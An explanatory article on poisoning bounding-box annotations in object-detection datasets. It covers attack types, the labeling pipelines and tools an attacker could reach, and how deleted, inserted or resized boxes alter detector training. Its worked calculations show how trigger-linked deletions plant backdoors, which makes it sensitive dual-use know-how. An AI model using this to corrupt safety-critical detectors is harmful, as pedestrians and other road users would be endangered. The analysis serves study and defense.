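# Poisoning bounding-box annotations in object detection training sets

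## What is a bounding-box annotation, and what does it mean to poison one?

Object detection is a computer vision task in which a program locates the objects in an image and names the class of each. Driver-assistance systems use it to detect pedestrians, and it is also used in surveillance cameras and medical image analysis. The programs, called detectors, learn from thousands of images in which people or other programs have drawn a rectangle around every object of interest and attached a class name such as "car" or "person". Each rectangle, stored as coordinates together with its class name, is a bounding-box annotation. Training adjusts the detector until its own rectangles and class names come close to the annotated ones.

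A detector trained this way can't be trusted unless its boxes can. Poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that a model trained on it malfunctions. With boxes, the change can be as small as one edited line in a text file.

### One street image as data

NVIDIA's *Data Input for Object Detection*, a guide to one of the company's training toolkits, contains a small example in the KITTI format, which takes its name from a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe. The annotation file for the image has one line per object. Stripped to the fields that matter here, it reads:

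| Class | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 587.01 | 173.33 | 614.12 | 200.12 |
| cyclist | 665.45 | 160.00 | 717.93 | 217.99 |
| pedestrian | 423.17 | 173.67 | 433.17 | 224.03 |

The numbers are pixel positions counted from the top-left corner of the image, so the pedestrian's box is 10 pixels wide and about 50 tall. The full format has 15 values per object, including its distance from the camera and how much of it is hidden, but NVIDIA's toolkit requires only the class and the four coordinates. Other formats store the same information as a position, a width and a height.

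Images and annotations are stored in separate folders and linked only by a shared file name. Anyone who can write to the annotation folder can therefore remove the pedestrian's label by deleting a line of text, without changing the photograph. The file also has no line describing the empty road, so a reader has to infer that the rest of the image contains nothing of interest, and the training program treats it the same way.

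### What a detector puts out, and how to score it

Given a new image, a detector returns a list much like the annotation file, but with a confidence score for each box, usually between 0 and 1. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes each detection as a box, a class and this score. Detectors consider many more candidates than they return. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, may start from some 20,000 candidate regions. A step called non-maximum suppression then discards candidates that largely overlap a more confident one.

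Researchers measure how well a predicted box matches an annotated one with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose a detector finds the car and the pedestrian in the street image but places both boxes 5 pixels too far to the right. The car is 27 pixels wide, so its predicted and annotated boxes share a strip 22 pixels wide and together cover a strip 32 pixels wide, which gives an IoU of 22/32, or 0.69. The pedestrian is only 10 pixels wide, so the same shift gives an IoU of 5/15, or 0.33. A detection normally counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, the car detection counts as correct but the pedestrian detection does not.

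Mean average precision (mAP) combines many such verdicts into one score. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector reports four. Ranked from most to least confident, its reports are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians found so far. The detector finds half the pedestrians at a precision of 1 and three quarters of them at a precision of 0.75. It never finds the last one. The average precision (AP) for the class is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A standard smoothing rule takes, for each level of recall, the best precision available at that level or above, so the AP here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If the same detector has an AP of 0.91 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80. Papers commonly report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 or average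 it over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a work on Indian street traffic, does the latter.

Because mAP averages over classes, it is a poor way to detect failure on a single class. If a detector's AP on one of 80 classes falls from 0.60 to zero, its mAP falls by less than 0.01.

### Attacks that wait for a trigger, and attacks that do not

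NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Adversaries' goals vary a good deal.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a printed patch, a particular T-shirt or an arrangement of ordinary objects. NIST traces the method to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, but worked as before on pictures without the patch. Backdoors are hard to notice because the buyer's tests don't contain the trigger, so the model performs well on them.

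The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for detectors as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the detector misbehaves as the attacker intended. If 200 pedestrians wear the trigger and the detector misses 184 of them, the ASR is 92%.

Papers count ASR differently, so an ASR from one paper is not directly comparable with an ASR from another. A detector can report the same object twice, once under the attacker's class and once under the true one. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, point out that ASR counts this as a success even though the true detection is still there. They therefore add a true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class. One attack in their tests scored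 high on both, with an ASR of 99% and a TDR of 76%. They also object to the habit of measuring disappearance by the fall in mAP on triggered images, since duplicate or badly placed boxes lower mAP even when no object vanishes.

Other poisoning needs no trigger and lowers accuracy for everyone who uses the model. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Its simplest form is label flipping, which may require mislabeling a large share of the training examples. NIST considers such attacks usually detectable because they lower standard performance scores. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned detectors in military applications, similarly argues that thorough testing will expose a detector that fails on a single class without a trigger. This is true as long as the test annotations are correct. If the test set comes from the same poisoned source, a detector could score well by reproducing the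 errors in its annotations.

The line between triggered and general attacks is not always clear. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses "untargeted" for an attack that can hide objects of any class, but only when its trigger is present. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) combines a trigger with an availability goal. The attack adds fake boxes to triggered training samples and keeps all the real ones. When the trigger appears, the detector produces many extra candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression removes most of them, so the final detections stay largely correct, but the extra work slows the system down.

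### Four changes to a box

An attacker with access to the street image's annotation file can make four kinds of edit. Deletion removes a box, such as the pedestrian's. Insertion adds a false box, such as one for a second pedestrian where the road is empty. Class change keeps the box's coordinates but changes the object's class, for example from cyclist to car. Resizing keeps the class but changes the box's dimensions.

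Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, built backdoors on detectors from deletion, insertion and class change. They named the attacks after their effects on the trained model: object disappearance, object generation and misclassification, the last either of objects near a trigger or of everything in the image. Edit and effect are worth keeping apart, because an object can disappear from a detector's output although nobody deleted a box. Resizing is the theme of *ShrinkBox* (2025), an attack that only shrinks the boxes of triggered objects. Its rationale is that an inspector will find nothing missing, out of place or misnamed. (Luo and colleagues had already used an extreme version, setting boxes to zero width and height.)

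People also make all these errors by accident. They overlook objects, box a shadow, pick the wrong class or draw boxes carelessly. These unintended errors are called annotation noise, and a single poisoned box may look no different from an accidental error.

An eligible box is one that meets the attacker's conditions. Dunnett and colleagues, for example, scale their trigger to a tenth of an object's shorter side and discard any trigger smaller than 4 pixels, so the object must measure at least 40 pixels each way. Only the cyclist in the street image qualifies. Because of such conditions, it is important to know what a stated amount of poison refers to. The image poison rate is the share of training images altered, and the box poison rate is the share of training boxes altered. If the street image is the whole dataset, an attacker who renames the cyclist produces an image poison rate of 100%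 and a box poison rate of one third.

### Three kinds of access

Attacks also differ in which parts of a training example the attacker can change. Chan and colleagues assume the attacker can change both the image and its boxes. The attacker stamps a pattern onto the image and edits the boxes to match the behavior they want from the detector.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with much less access, who can edit annotations but cannot alter an image, add a new one or interfere with training. This matches the case where a customer outsources only the labeling. The trigger must therefore already be in the images. Zhao and colleagues use a person holding an umbrella overhead, and they find such scenes from the coordinates of the "person" and "umbrella" boxes alone.

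The reverse case leaves every box correct and changes only pixels. Dunnett and colleagues describe one such attack by Cheng and colleagues, who place triggers in the background of training images, where there is no object. The detector then learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object.

| What the attacker changes | Example | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Image and annotation | Chan and colleagues put a pattern on a person and delete that person's box | An odd pattern, and a box that is missing or wrong |
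| Annotation only (annotation-only poisoning) | Zhao and colleagues delete or rename the "person" box under an umbrella | A missing or wrong box in an untouched photograph |
| Image only (clean-annotation poisoning) | Cheng and colleagues put patterns in the background | An odd pattern at most; every box is correct |

Much of the literature calls image-only attacks "clean-label", a term from classification, where it means that the attacker does not control the labels. The term is used loosely in detection. For example, Zhao and colleagues call Luo's attack clean-label even though the attack shrinks boxes to zero size. "Clean-annotation" is stricter and requires the boxes and classes to match what a person sees in the picture.

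### Why detection offers more to attack than classification

An image classifier's training set has one label per image, while a detection dataset can have many. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced a standard dataset of everyday scenes, reports an average of 7.7 labeled objects and 3.5 categories per image, compared with fewer than three objects and fewer than two categories in the older ImageNet and Pascal VOC. An attacker can corrupt the annotation of one object and leave the others correct, so that most of the image's annotations still pass a spot check. An attacker can also use a relation between two boxes as a trigger, such as a person under an umbrella, which a dataset with one label per image cannot record.

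Each of those labels also has a location. Training therefore penalizes a detector for misplaced boxes as well as wrong classes, and an attacker can target either. *AutoDetect* lists four possible goals: misclassification, detection in the wrong place, too many detections and no detection at all. ShrinkBox depends entirely on location, since a box that is too small can distort an estimate of the distance to the car ahead even though its class is right.

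The largest difference from classification is that in detection, the absence of a box works as a label. Every picture in a classifier's training set has a label, so a reviewer can check for false ones. Training a detector sorts candidate regions into positive samples, which it treats as containing an object, and negative samples, which it treats as background, and an object without a box generally falls among the negatives. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that making an object disappear amounts to misclassifying it, with "background" as the target class. An attacker can therefore poison the training set by omitting a box, and a reviewer who checks every box in the file will not find the omission. Regions without an object also have no labels, which affects scoring. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) rejects plain accuracy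 for detectors because there is no clear way to count correct rejections without such labels.

Defenders also cannot simply reuse defenses built for classifiers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that established classifier defenses implicitly assume one label per image. They also describe scene-level attacks, in which one trigger disturbs the detection of every object in view.

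Backdooring a detector can still be difficult. Chan and colleagues considered detectors harder to backdoor than classifiers because the model has to learn how a trigger relates to several objects, not just to a whole image, and because detectors have several interacting parts. Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoned data alone often failed to produce a reliable backdoor, even when they raised the share of poisoned data to its maximum.

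## Who can change the boxes in a training set?

To poison a box, an attacker needs a way to write to it, and a good many people have one. Somebody collects the images. Crowd workers, a vendor's staff or a model draw the boxes, and reviewers accept or reject them. Engineers merge the results into annotation files, store them and sometimes publish them for others to download. Projects differ in the details, but access usually looks something like this:

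| Step | Who acts | What they can do to the boxes | What might reveal tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Photographers, drivers, web crawlers | Nothing directly, but they decide what the images show | Filtering of images, limits on photos per source |
| Drawing | Crowd workers or vendor staff | Any change, within the images they receive | Other workers' answers, test items |
| Pre-labeling | Whoever builds or supplies the labeling model | Any change, across the whole dataset | Comparison with boxes that people drew unaided |
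| Review | Senior annotators, the customer's staff | Pass bad boxes, reject or "correct" good ones | A second reviewer |
| Merging and storage | Engineers, administrators of the labeling tool | Any change to any box | Change logs, comparison with a backup |
| Release | The publisher, mirror sites, people who re-label the data | Any change in the copy they distribute | Comparison with the original file |

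*TransCAB* (2022) presents a backdoor attack that leaves every box correct. It lists four ways for poison to enter a training set: an outsourced labeler, a volunteer contributor, an image on the web that the victim later downloads, and a malicious insider. Someone who plants an image on the web does not draw or edit any boxes, so that route suits attacks on images better than attacks on annotations.

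### How COCO got its boxes

COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, is a useful example because *Microsoft COCO* describes its labeling procedure in detail, including the vote counts. The team downloaded the photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and took at most five that the same photographer had shot within a short time, which limits how much a single hostile uploader could contribute. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then labeled the images in three stages.

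In the first stage of COCO's annotation, eight workers marked which of 91 categories each image contained. A category counted as present if any of them marked it. In the second stage, eight workers put a cross on each instance of a given category, up to ten crosses per worker. In the third, a single worker traced the outline of each instance. The team computed tight boxes from the outlines, so a worker would have had to alter an outline to alter a box.

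Tracing took the most work of any stage, more than 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, so each object got only one tracer. To make up for this, the team required workers to pass a training task for each category, and only about one in three did. Other workers then judged the finished outlines in grids of 64. Each grid contained four outlines that the team already knew to be bad, and a judge had to find at least three of them to complete the task. Three judges saw each outline. If any objected, two more voted, and the outline needed four favorable votes out of five. If an outline was rejected, its object went back into the pool for someone else to trace. The team also threw out all the work of approved workers who kept producing poor outlines.

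### What each check is good for

Having several people label the same image is the best of these checks against deletion. *Microsoft COCO* estimates that if each worker has at least a 50% chance of marking an unambiguous object, all eight workers on an image will miss it at most 0.4% of the time (0.5 to the eighth power). Deliberate omission by all eight is even less likely. If an attacker controls 10% of the worker accounts and the marketplace assigns tasks at random, the attacker would control all eight workers on about one image in 100 million.

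The same rule makes it easy to insert a false category, because one vote is enough to add it. With 10% of the accounts, the attacker would have at least one worker on 57% of the images. COCO's designers accepted false entries at this stage because later stages could remove them. Changing a class is harder than adding one. If one worker marks a cyclist as a car, the other seven will mark the cyclist correctly, so the right label would probably remain alongside the wrong one.

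An attacker could delete an object more easily at the third stage, which lacks the redundancy of the earlier stages. The worker who receives an object to trace can report that the image contains nothing of that category, or that others have already traced every instance. The paper describes no vote on such reports. If the team accepted them from a single worker, that worker could remove an object that eight others had found.

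Consensus voting on finished outlines is effective against insertions and large changes in size. Suppose each judge, deciding independently, has a 90% chance of objecting to an outline drawn around empty road. Under COCO's rule, that outline would survive about once in 800 tries. If an outline is only slightly too small and each judge has a 30% chance of objecting, it would survive 56% of the time. Voting can't catch a deletion, because judges have no outline to reject.

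The known-bad outlines are what labeling companies call gold-standard items, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the real ones. They work well against people who click at random or don't understand the instructions, but much less well against a competent worker who wants to corrupt one kind of scene and does everything else well. Such a worker would pass unless the test items included that kind of scene. In COCO, the workers who completed the most jobs also had the highest precision, so a manager would have had good reason to trust a prolific account.

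The remaining check is a spot check, in which a reviewer opens a random sample of images. Spot checks work better when more of the images are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues, whose attack hides or renames people under umbrellas by editing only the annotations, poisoned 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images. A random sample of 200 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and would include three on average. The reviewer would still have to notice the missing boxes, and most reviewers would take three missing boxes in 200 crowded photographs for oversights rather than an attack.

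### A driving dataset labeled by a vendor

Companies that build driving systems often pay other companies to draw their boxes. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that the self-driving company nuTonomy recorded in Boston and Singapore with its own cars. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each and 1.4 million three-dimensional boxes, which give each object's position, size and heading. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the labeling company Scale annotated the data and nuTonomy staff did quality control.

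An outsider can't upload a picture to nuScenes and would have to stage something in the street for its cars to record. But a dataset maker that hires an annotation company may know little about the people who draw the boxes. Caesar and colleagues credit the accuracy of their annotations to "expert annotators and multiple validation steps", which is too little detail for the kind of calculation that COCO's vote counts allow.

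Video provides a check that single photographs lack. The annotators labeled two frames per second and followed each object through the scene for as long as at least one lidar (laser ranging) or radar point fell on it. A pedestrian who stays in view for a whole scene therefore has about 40 boxes, and deleting one leaves an obvious gap. To avoid that gap, an attacker would need to delete all of the pedestrian's boxes. A reviewer would then have to notice one missing pedestrian in frames that contain an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles.

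### When a model draws the boxes first

Drawing boxes in three dimensions is slow. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024), a study of how to choose which driving data to label, cites about 114 seconds per box for an experienced annotator and about 30 seconds with the help of a detector. At those rates, the boxes in nuScenes would take about 44,000 hours by hand and 12,000 hours with help. This creates a strong incentive to let a model propose boxes and have people correct them. The study also argues that expert annotators should stay involved because the application is so risky.

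*Multimodal Transformer for Automatic 3D Annotation and Object Detection* (2022) describes a labeling model that was trained on 500 frames and then used to re-label all 34,149 frames in the training and validation sets of nuScenes. The model was given a 2D box around each object and estimated the 3D one. It re-labeled about 68 frames for every frame it was trained on, so an attacker who corrupted a few dozen of the 500 might alter far more boxes in the final dataset than they edited, though the paper doesn't test this. The new boxes had an average IoU of about 0.74 with the human ones. If an unpoisoned model's boxes already differ that much from human ones, a reviewer will have trouble telling a deliberately shrunken box from an ordinary one.

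A labeling model also makes it less useful to have several workers annotate the same image. COCO's eight workers were valuable because their mistakes were mostly independent. If all eight start from the same proposed boxes and the model missed a pedestrian, they are all more likely to miss that pedestrian too.

One way to check a labeling model is to compare its output with boxes that people drew unaided. In one experiment, *OpenBox* (2025) trains a detector on automatically annotated driving data and tests it on human-annotated data. This kind of test can expose a labeling model that regularly misses cyclists, but it would expose a backdoor in that model only if the human-annotated data happened to contain the trigger.

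### Labeling tools, stored files and later copies

Once the boxes are collected in one place, an attacker can change them without other workers' approval. Anyone with full access to the labeling tool or the merged files can delete boxes after the final review, even if eight people agreed on them.

Three 2026 vulnerability records for CVAT, a widely available open-source annotation tool, describe ways users could exceed the permissions of their roles. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-23526* (2026), users with staff status could promote themselves to superuser and gain full access to the data in the system. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 2.54.0. *CVE-2026-44369* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how someone who could edit a task's annotation guide could hide code in it. The code would run with the privileges of whoever opened the guide,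 including an administrator. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73221* (2026) describes a less serious flaw that let ordinary workers view and cancel other people's automatic annotation requests, which does not by itself change a box. CVAT's developers have fixed all three flaws. None of the records includes a report of an actual attack.

Public datasets keep changing after release, which gives attackers another chance to alter the boxes. COCO's team published its training and validation annotations, and other researchers have extended nuScenes with annotations of their own. Someone who downloads a converted, cleaned or re-labeled copy depends on everyone who handled it. If an attacker edited only the boxes, checking the photographs would find nothing. Comparing the annotation file with the original, or comparing their checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents), would reveal a change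 to even a single line. This works only if the user wants the original boxes. Someone using a version meant to correct thousands of errors would expect thousands of differences.

### What has gone wrong at labeling companies

Recent incidents at Scale AI, the company that had labeled nuScenes, bear on how hard it would be for an attacker to join a labeling workforce. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation of the company. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors reportedly flooded a project for Google with gibberish and chatbot output, and many got paid for it. A former manager said there were no background checks, and some people the company removed came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before customers received anything.

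The project concerned text and the contractors wanted money, so the case differs considerably from sabotaging boxes, but the weakness in identity checks is relevant to both. A company that can't keep a banned spammer out will also struggle to stop one attacker from running many accounts, and redundancy only protects against an attacker who controls a few.

In *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Ticong (2025) reports another lapse at the same company. Business Insider journalists found 85 project documents, including instructions and training data, that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Instructions may be a more attractive target than the boxes. If a labeling guide told workers to skip partly hidden pedestrians, hundreds of honest workers would leave out those boxes, and their labels would agree. Ticong reports no tampering, and Scale AI said it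 had disabled public sharing.

In 2026, Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach that began with malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that an extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Both articles are about stolen data, and neither mentions altered labels. Still, intruders who can reach a labeling company's databases may also be able to change them.

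None of these incidents is a confirmed case of malicious box poisoning, and the attack papers cited here don't document one either, since the researchers poisoned the datasets themselves. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a customer who finds a deleted box will normally just put it back.

### The access that attack papers assume

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry about how exposed their systems were. About 72% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. The researchers compared these answers with the assumptions in attack papers. Of 32 papers on backdoors, mostly in computer vision, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training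 data. Few respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, and the researchers concluded that the literature often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice. They also mention that an earlier survey of theirs found cases of poisoning in practice.

These figures are only a rough guide to the risk for boxes. The survey covered AI of every kind, and only about 9% of respondents' companies were in the automotive industry or supplied it. Its questions were about third-party access in general and didn't single out labeling vendors, so a company that outsources its box labeling might still have described its data as inaccessible. Even among respondents with inaccessible training data, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources. And 48% of all respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, so a labeling model may come from outside too.

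A backdoor attacker normally needs access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished system. The survey found that only 4.7% of respondents gave third parties both. Input access is easy to get when the detector is in a car or a street camera, because anyone can supply an input by walking past.

Among the attacks on detectors, the one by Zhao and colleagues requires the least access. The attacker needs only labeling access, even when the customer audits the returned data. But people with labeling access differ widely in how many labels they can change. The attack works only if more than 0.9% of the training images are poisoned, which is about 1,065 images in COCO. Only 1,779 images contain a suitable umbrella scene, so the attacker has to reach roughly 60% of those scenes. A crowd worker who labels a random 1% of the dataset would see about 18 of them, and almost certainly could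 not carry out the attack alone. The vendor's management, an administrator of the labeling tool, or the supplier of a labeling model could reach enough of them.

At the other extreme, Dunnett and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training process, because they found poisoned data alone too unreliable. People who draw, review or store boxes don't have that control. The researchers argue that the assumption is reasonable because many companies rent cloud services to train their models or start from someone else's pretrained weights.

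## How does a wrong box change what a detector learns?

During training, a detector makes a large, fixed number of predictions for each image. The training program uses the annotation file to work out what each prediction should have been, called its target. A formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from their targets, and training adjusts the network step by step to reduce the loss. A poisoned box harms training by changing targets, and editing one line of the annotation file can change many of them.

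*Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) reports that YOLOv3, a popular fast detector, predicts 120,960 boxes for a single image of 1024 by 1920 pixels. An annotation file might list three objects, so training needs a rule for which predictions to treat as positive samples, which to treat as negative samples, and which to leave out of the loss calculation.

The rule for choosing positives and negatives affects a detector's accuracy even with clean data. *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2019) compared two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, after removing the incidental differences between them. RetinaNet scored an AP of 37.0% and FCOS 37.8%. When each detector used the other's rule, the scores swapped almost exactly.

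### One box on a grid of points

FCOS lays a grid of points over the image and treats any point inside an annotated box as a candidate positive. If the points are 8 pixels apart (a "stride" of 8), a 96-by-96-pixel box around a cyclist covers 12 by 12 points, or 144. Each point has the target class "cyclist" and four target distances, one to each side of the box.

If an attacker deletes the box, those 144 points no longer lie inside it and become negatives. The cyclist is still in the photograph, so training now pushes the network to give background scores to 144 points that show a cyclist. The other kinds of edit work on the same points differently:

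| Edit | Effect on the targets, at most |
|---|---|
| Deletion of the box | 144 positives become negatives |
| Insertion of a 96 by 96 box on empty road | 144 negatives become positives, with a class and four distances |
| Class change from cyclist to car | 144 points stay positive and keep their distances, but their target class is now "car" |
| Resizing to 48 by 48 around the same center | 36 points stay positive with shorter distances, and 108 become negatives |

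Changing only a box's class label still lets the detector learn that an object is there and where its edges are. Deleting the box removes that information and trains the detector to treat the object as background.

The figure of 144 is an upper limit. FCOS uses five grids, from fine to coarse, for objects of different sizes. According to *DSLA* (2022), a point counts as positive only if its largest distance to a side of the box falls within the range set for its grid. If the limit for the finest grid were 64 pixels, only the 16 points nearest the cyclist's center would count as positive on it, and a coarser grid would supply the remaining positives. Points that also lie inside a neighboring box can stay positive for that neighbor after the deletion.

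### Objectness and no-object terms in YOLO

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced the YOLO family of detectors. The original version divides an image into 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. The cell containing an object's center is responsible for that object, through whichever of its two predicted boxes overlaps the annotation more. The loss is a sum of squared errors:

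loss = 5 × (position and size errors) + (confidence errors of responsible boxes) + 0.5 × (confidence errors of all other boxes) + (class errors)

The objectness term is the confidence error of a responsible box, where the target confidence is the IoU between the predicted box and the annotated one. The no-object term is the confidence error of every other box, where the target is zero. Position errors count only for responsible boxes, and class errors count only in cells that contain an object.

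Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9. With the annotation in place, the confidence error is zero. If someone has deleted the annotation, the same prediction adds 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, to the loss. Lowering the confidence to 0.1 reduces that to 0.005, so training moves the network in that direction. Deleting the box also removes the position and class terms for the pedestrian, so the network learns nothing else from that pedestrian.

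Redmon and colleagues gave empty cells' confidence loss a weight of 0.5 to keep training stable, not for security. Most cells are empty, and the researchers found that these cells' push toward zero confidence often overpowered the signal from cells with objects. As a side effect, a missing box adds less to the loss than a false one, which gets the full objectness term and a position term weighted at 5.

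*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) assigns one predicted box to each object and ignores other boxes whose IoU with the object exceeds 0.5, so those boxes add nothing to the loss. Deleting an annotation therefore turns the assigned box from a positive into a negative, and the ignored boxes become negatives too.

The no-object term applies to anything outside the boxes, whether or not the annotations are right. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) bases its background-trigger attack on this.

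### Sampling in Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain an object of any class, and the second classifies the objects in those regions.

The proposal stage starts from reference boxes called anchors, nine at each of about 2,400 positions. An anchor is positive if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. Any other anchor is negative if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Training ignores the rest. Because negatives would otherwise dominate, training randomly samples 256 anchors per image, at most half of them positive, and fills any shortfall in positives with negatives.

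Under this sampling, the anchors that match a false box are used in training far more often than those that matched a deleted one. Suppose 10 anchors match a pedestrian, 20 match other objects and 6,000 are negatives. If an attacker deletes the pedestrian's box, its 10 anchors become negatives, and the program draws 236 of the resulting 6,010. On average, 0.4 of the 10 are drawn, so most passes over the image include none of them. If the attacker instead inserts a false box that 10 anchors match, all 10 enter the sample on every pass. Changing a box's class has no effect on the proposal stage, which doesn't use class names.

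The classification stage follows the procedure in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which takes 64 proposed regions per image. A quarter of them have an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box. The rest serve as background, and their highest IoU with any annotated box must be between 0.1 and 0.5. If a pedestrian stands alone and their box is deleted, the regions around them no longer overlap any annotation, so the classification stage never trains on those regions as background. It can still do so if the regions overlap another annotated box, such as a car's, or if an implementation lowers the 0.1 minimum to zero.

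### One-to-one matching in DETR

DETR, the detector Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, makes a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image. An algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing that best matches class and position overall. Every unpaired prediction gets the target "no object".

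Carion and colleagues divided the weight of the "no object" term by 10 to stop unpaired predictions from dominating the loss, and they compared this to the sampling in Faster R-CNN. With 100 predictions and 7 annotated objects, the 93 unpaired predictions have a combined weight of 9.3, compared with 7 for the objects. Deleting one box removes an object target of weight 1 and adds a "no object" target of weight 0.1.

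### Why it matters which boxes are missing

These rules determine how much a single wrong box affects training, but the pattern of wrong boxes across the dataset matters at least as much, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a fraction q of all pedestrian boxes is missing at random, so that the pedestrians without boxes look just like the others. In training, a region that clearly shows a pedestrian has the target 1 in a share 1 − q of cases and the target 0 in the remaining share q. Nothing in the picture separates the two, so the network has to give all these regions about the same confidence, p. The usual loss for such yes-or-no targets is cross-entropy, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, write as −log p when the target is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The average loss is therefore:

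L(p) = −(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p)

The slope of the average loss with respect to the predicted confidence p is −(1 − q)/p + q/(1 − p), where q is the fraction of boxes that are missing. The slope is zero when p = 1 − q. If 20% of the boxes are missing, a confidence of 0.8 for a clearly visible pedestrian minimizes the loss. A network that always output 0.99 would have an average loss of 0.93, compared with 0.50 at the optimum.

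Confidence scores for less clear regions fall in the same proportion. If a blurry shape is a pedestrian half the time, its best confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Every score is multiplied by 1 − q, so the order of the detections stays the same. mAP depends only on the order within each class, as Redmon and Farhadi complain, so it should change little. A user who discards every detection below a fixed confidence would still notice a difference, because a pedestrian who used to score 0.6 now scores 0.48.

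The effect is different when the missing boxes share a visible feature, such as a certain T-shirt. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pedestrian boxes, 200 of them around people in that T-shirt. If an attacker deletes 200 boxes at random, the missing fraction q is 0.02 and the best confidence is 0.98 for everyone. If the attacker instead deletes the 200 boxes around people in the T-shirt, q is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else, so the best confidence is 0 for people in the T-shirt and 1 for the rest. The box poison rate is 2% in both cases, but only the deletion linked to the T-shirt creates a backdoor.

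The same logic applies to inserted boxes and changed classes. If false boxes are scattered over empty road, far more road regions have no box, so the best confidence there stays close to 0. If the false boxes always sit on the same unusual road marking, the best confidence at that marking approaches 1. Relabeling a random tenth of cyclists as cars makes the best confidence for a cyclist 0.9 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "car", while relabeling every cyclist with a yellow helmet makes "car" the best answer for cyclists with yellow helmets.

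An attacker who alters only some of the boxes with the feature gets a partial effect. Deleting 60% of them gives a best confidence of 0.4, just under a cutoff of 0.5. The umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues also needed a minimum of around 60% of the suitable scenes. The agreement may be a coincidence, since cutoffs vary and the calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real detector.

### Where the assumptions fail

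The calculation describes the optimum that training would reach with enough data and time. It assumes that the network can make out the feature at its working resolution and that it learns general patterns instead of memorizing individual images. A feature that appears in only a few images may influence training too weakly for the network to get near this optimum.

For the confidence ranking to stay the same, missing boxes also have to be unrelated to features such as size. If annotators miss small, distant pedestrians more often than large ones, the detector's confidence drops more for the small ones, and the ranking changes.

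Another assumption is that positives and negatives count equally, which the detectors described above mostly avoid. If a negative counts w times as much as a positive, the best confidence becomes:

p = (1 − q) / (1 − q + wq)

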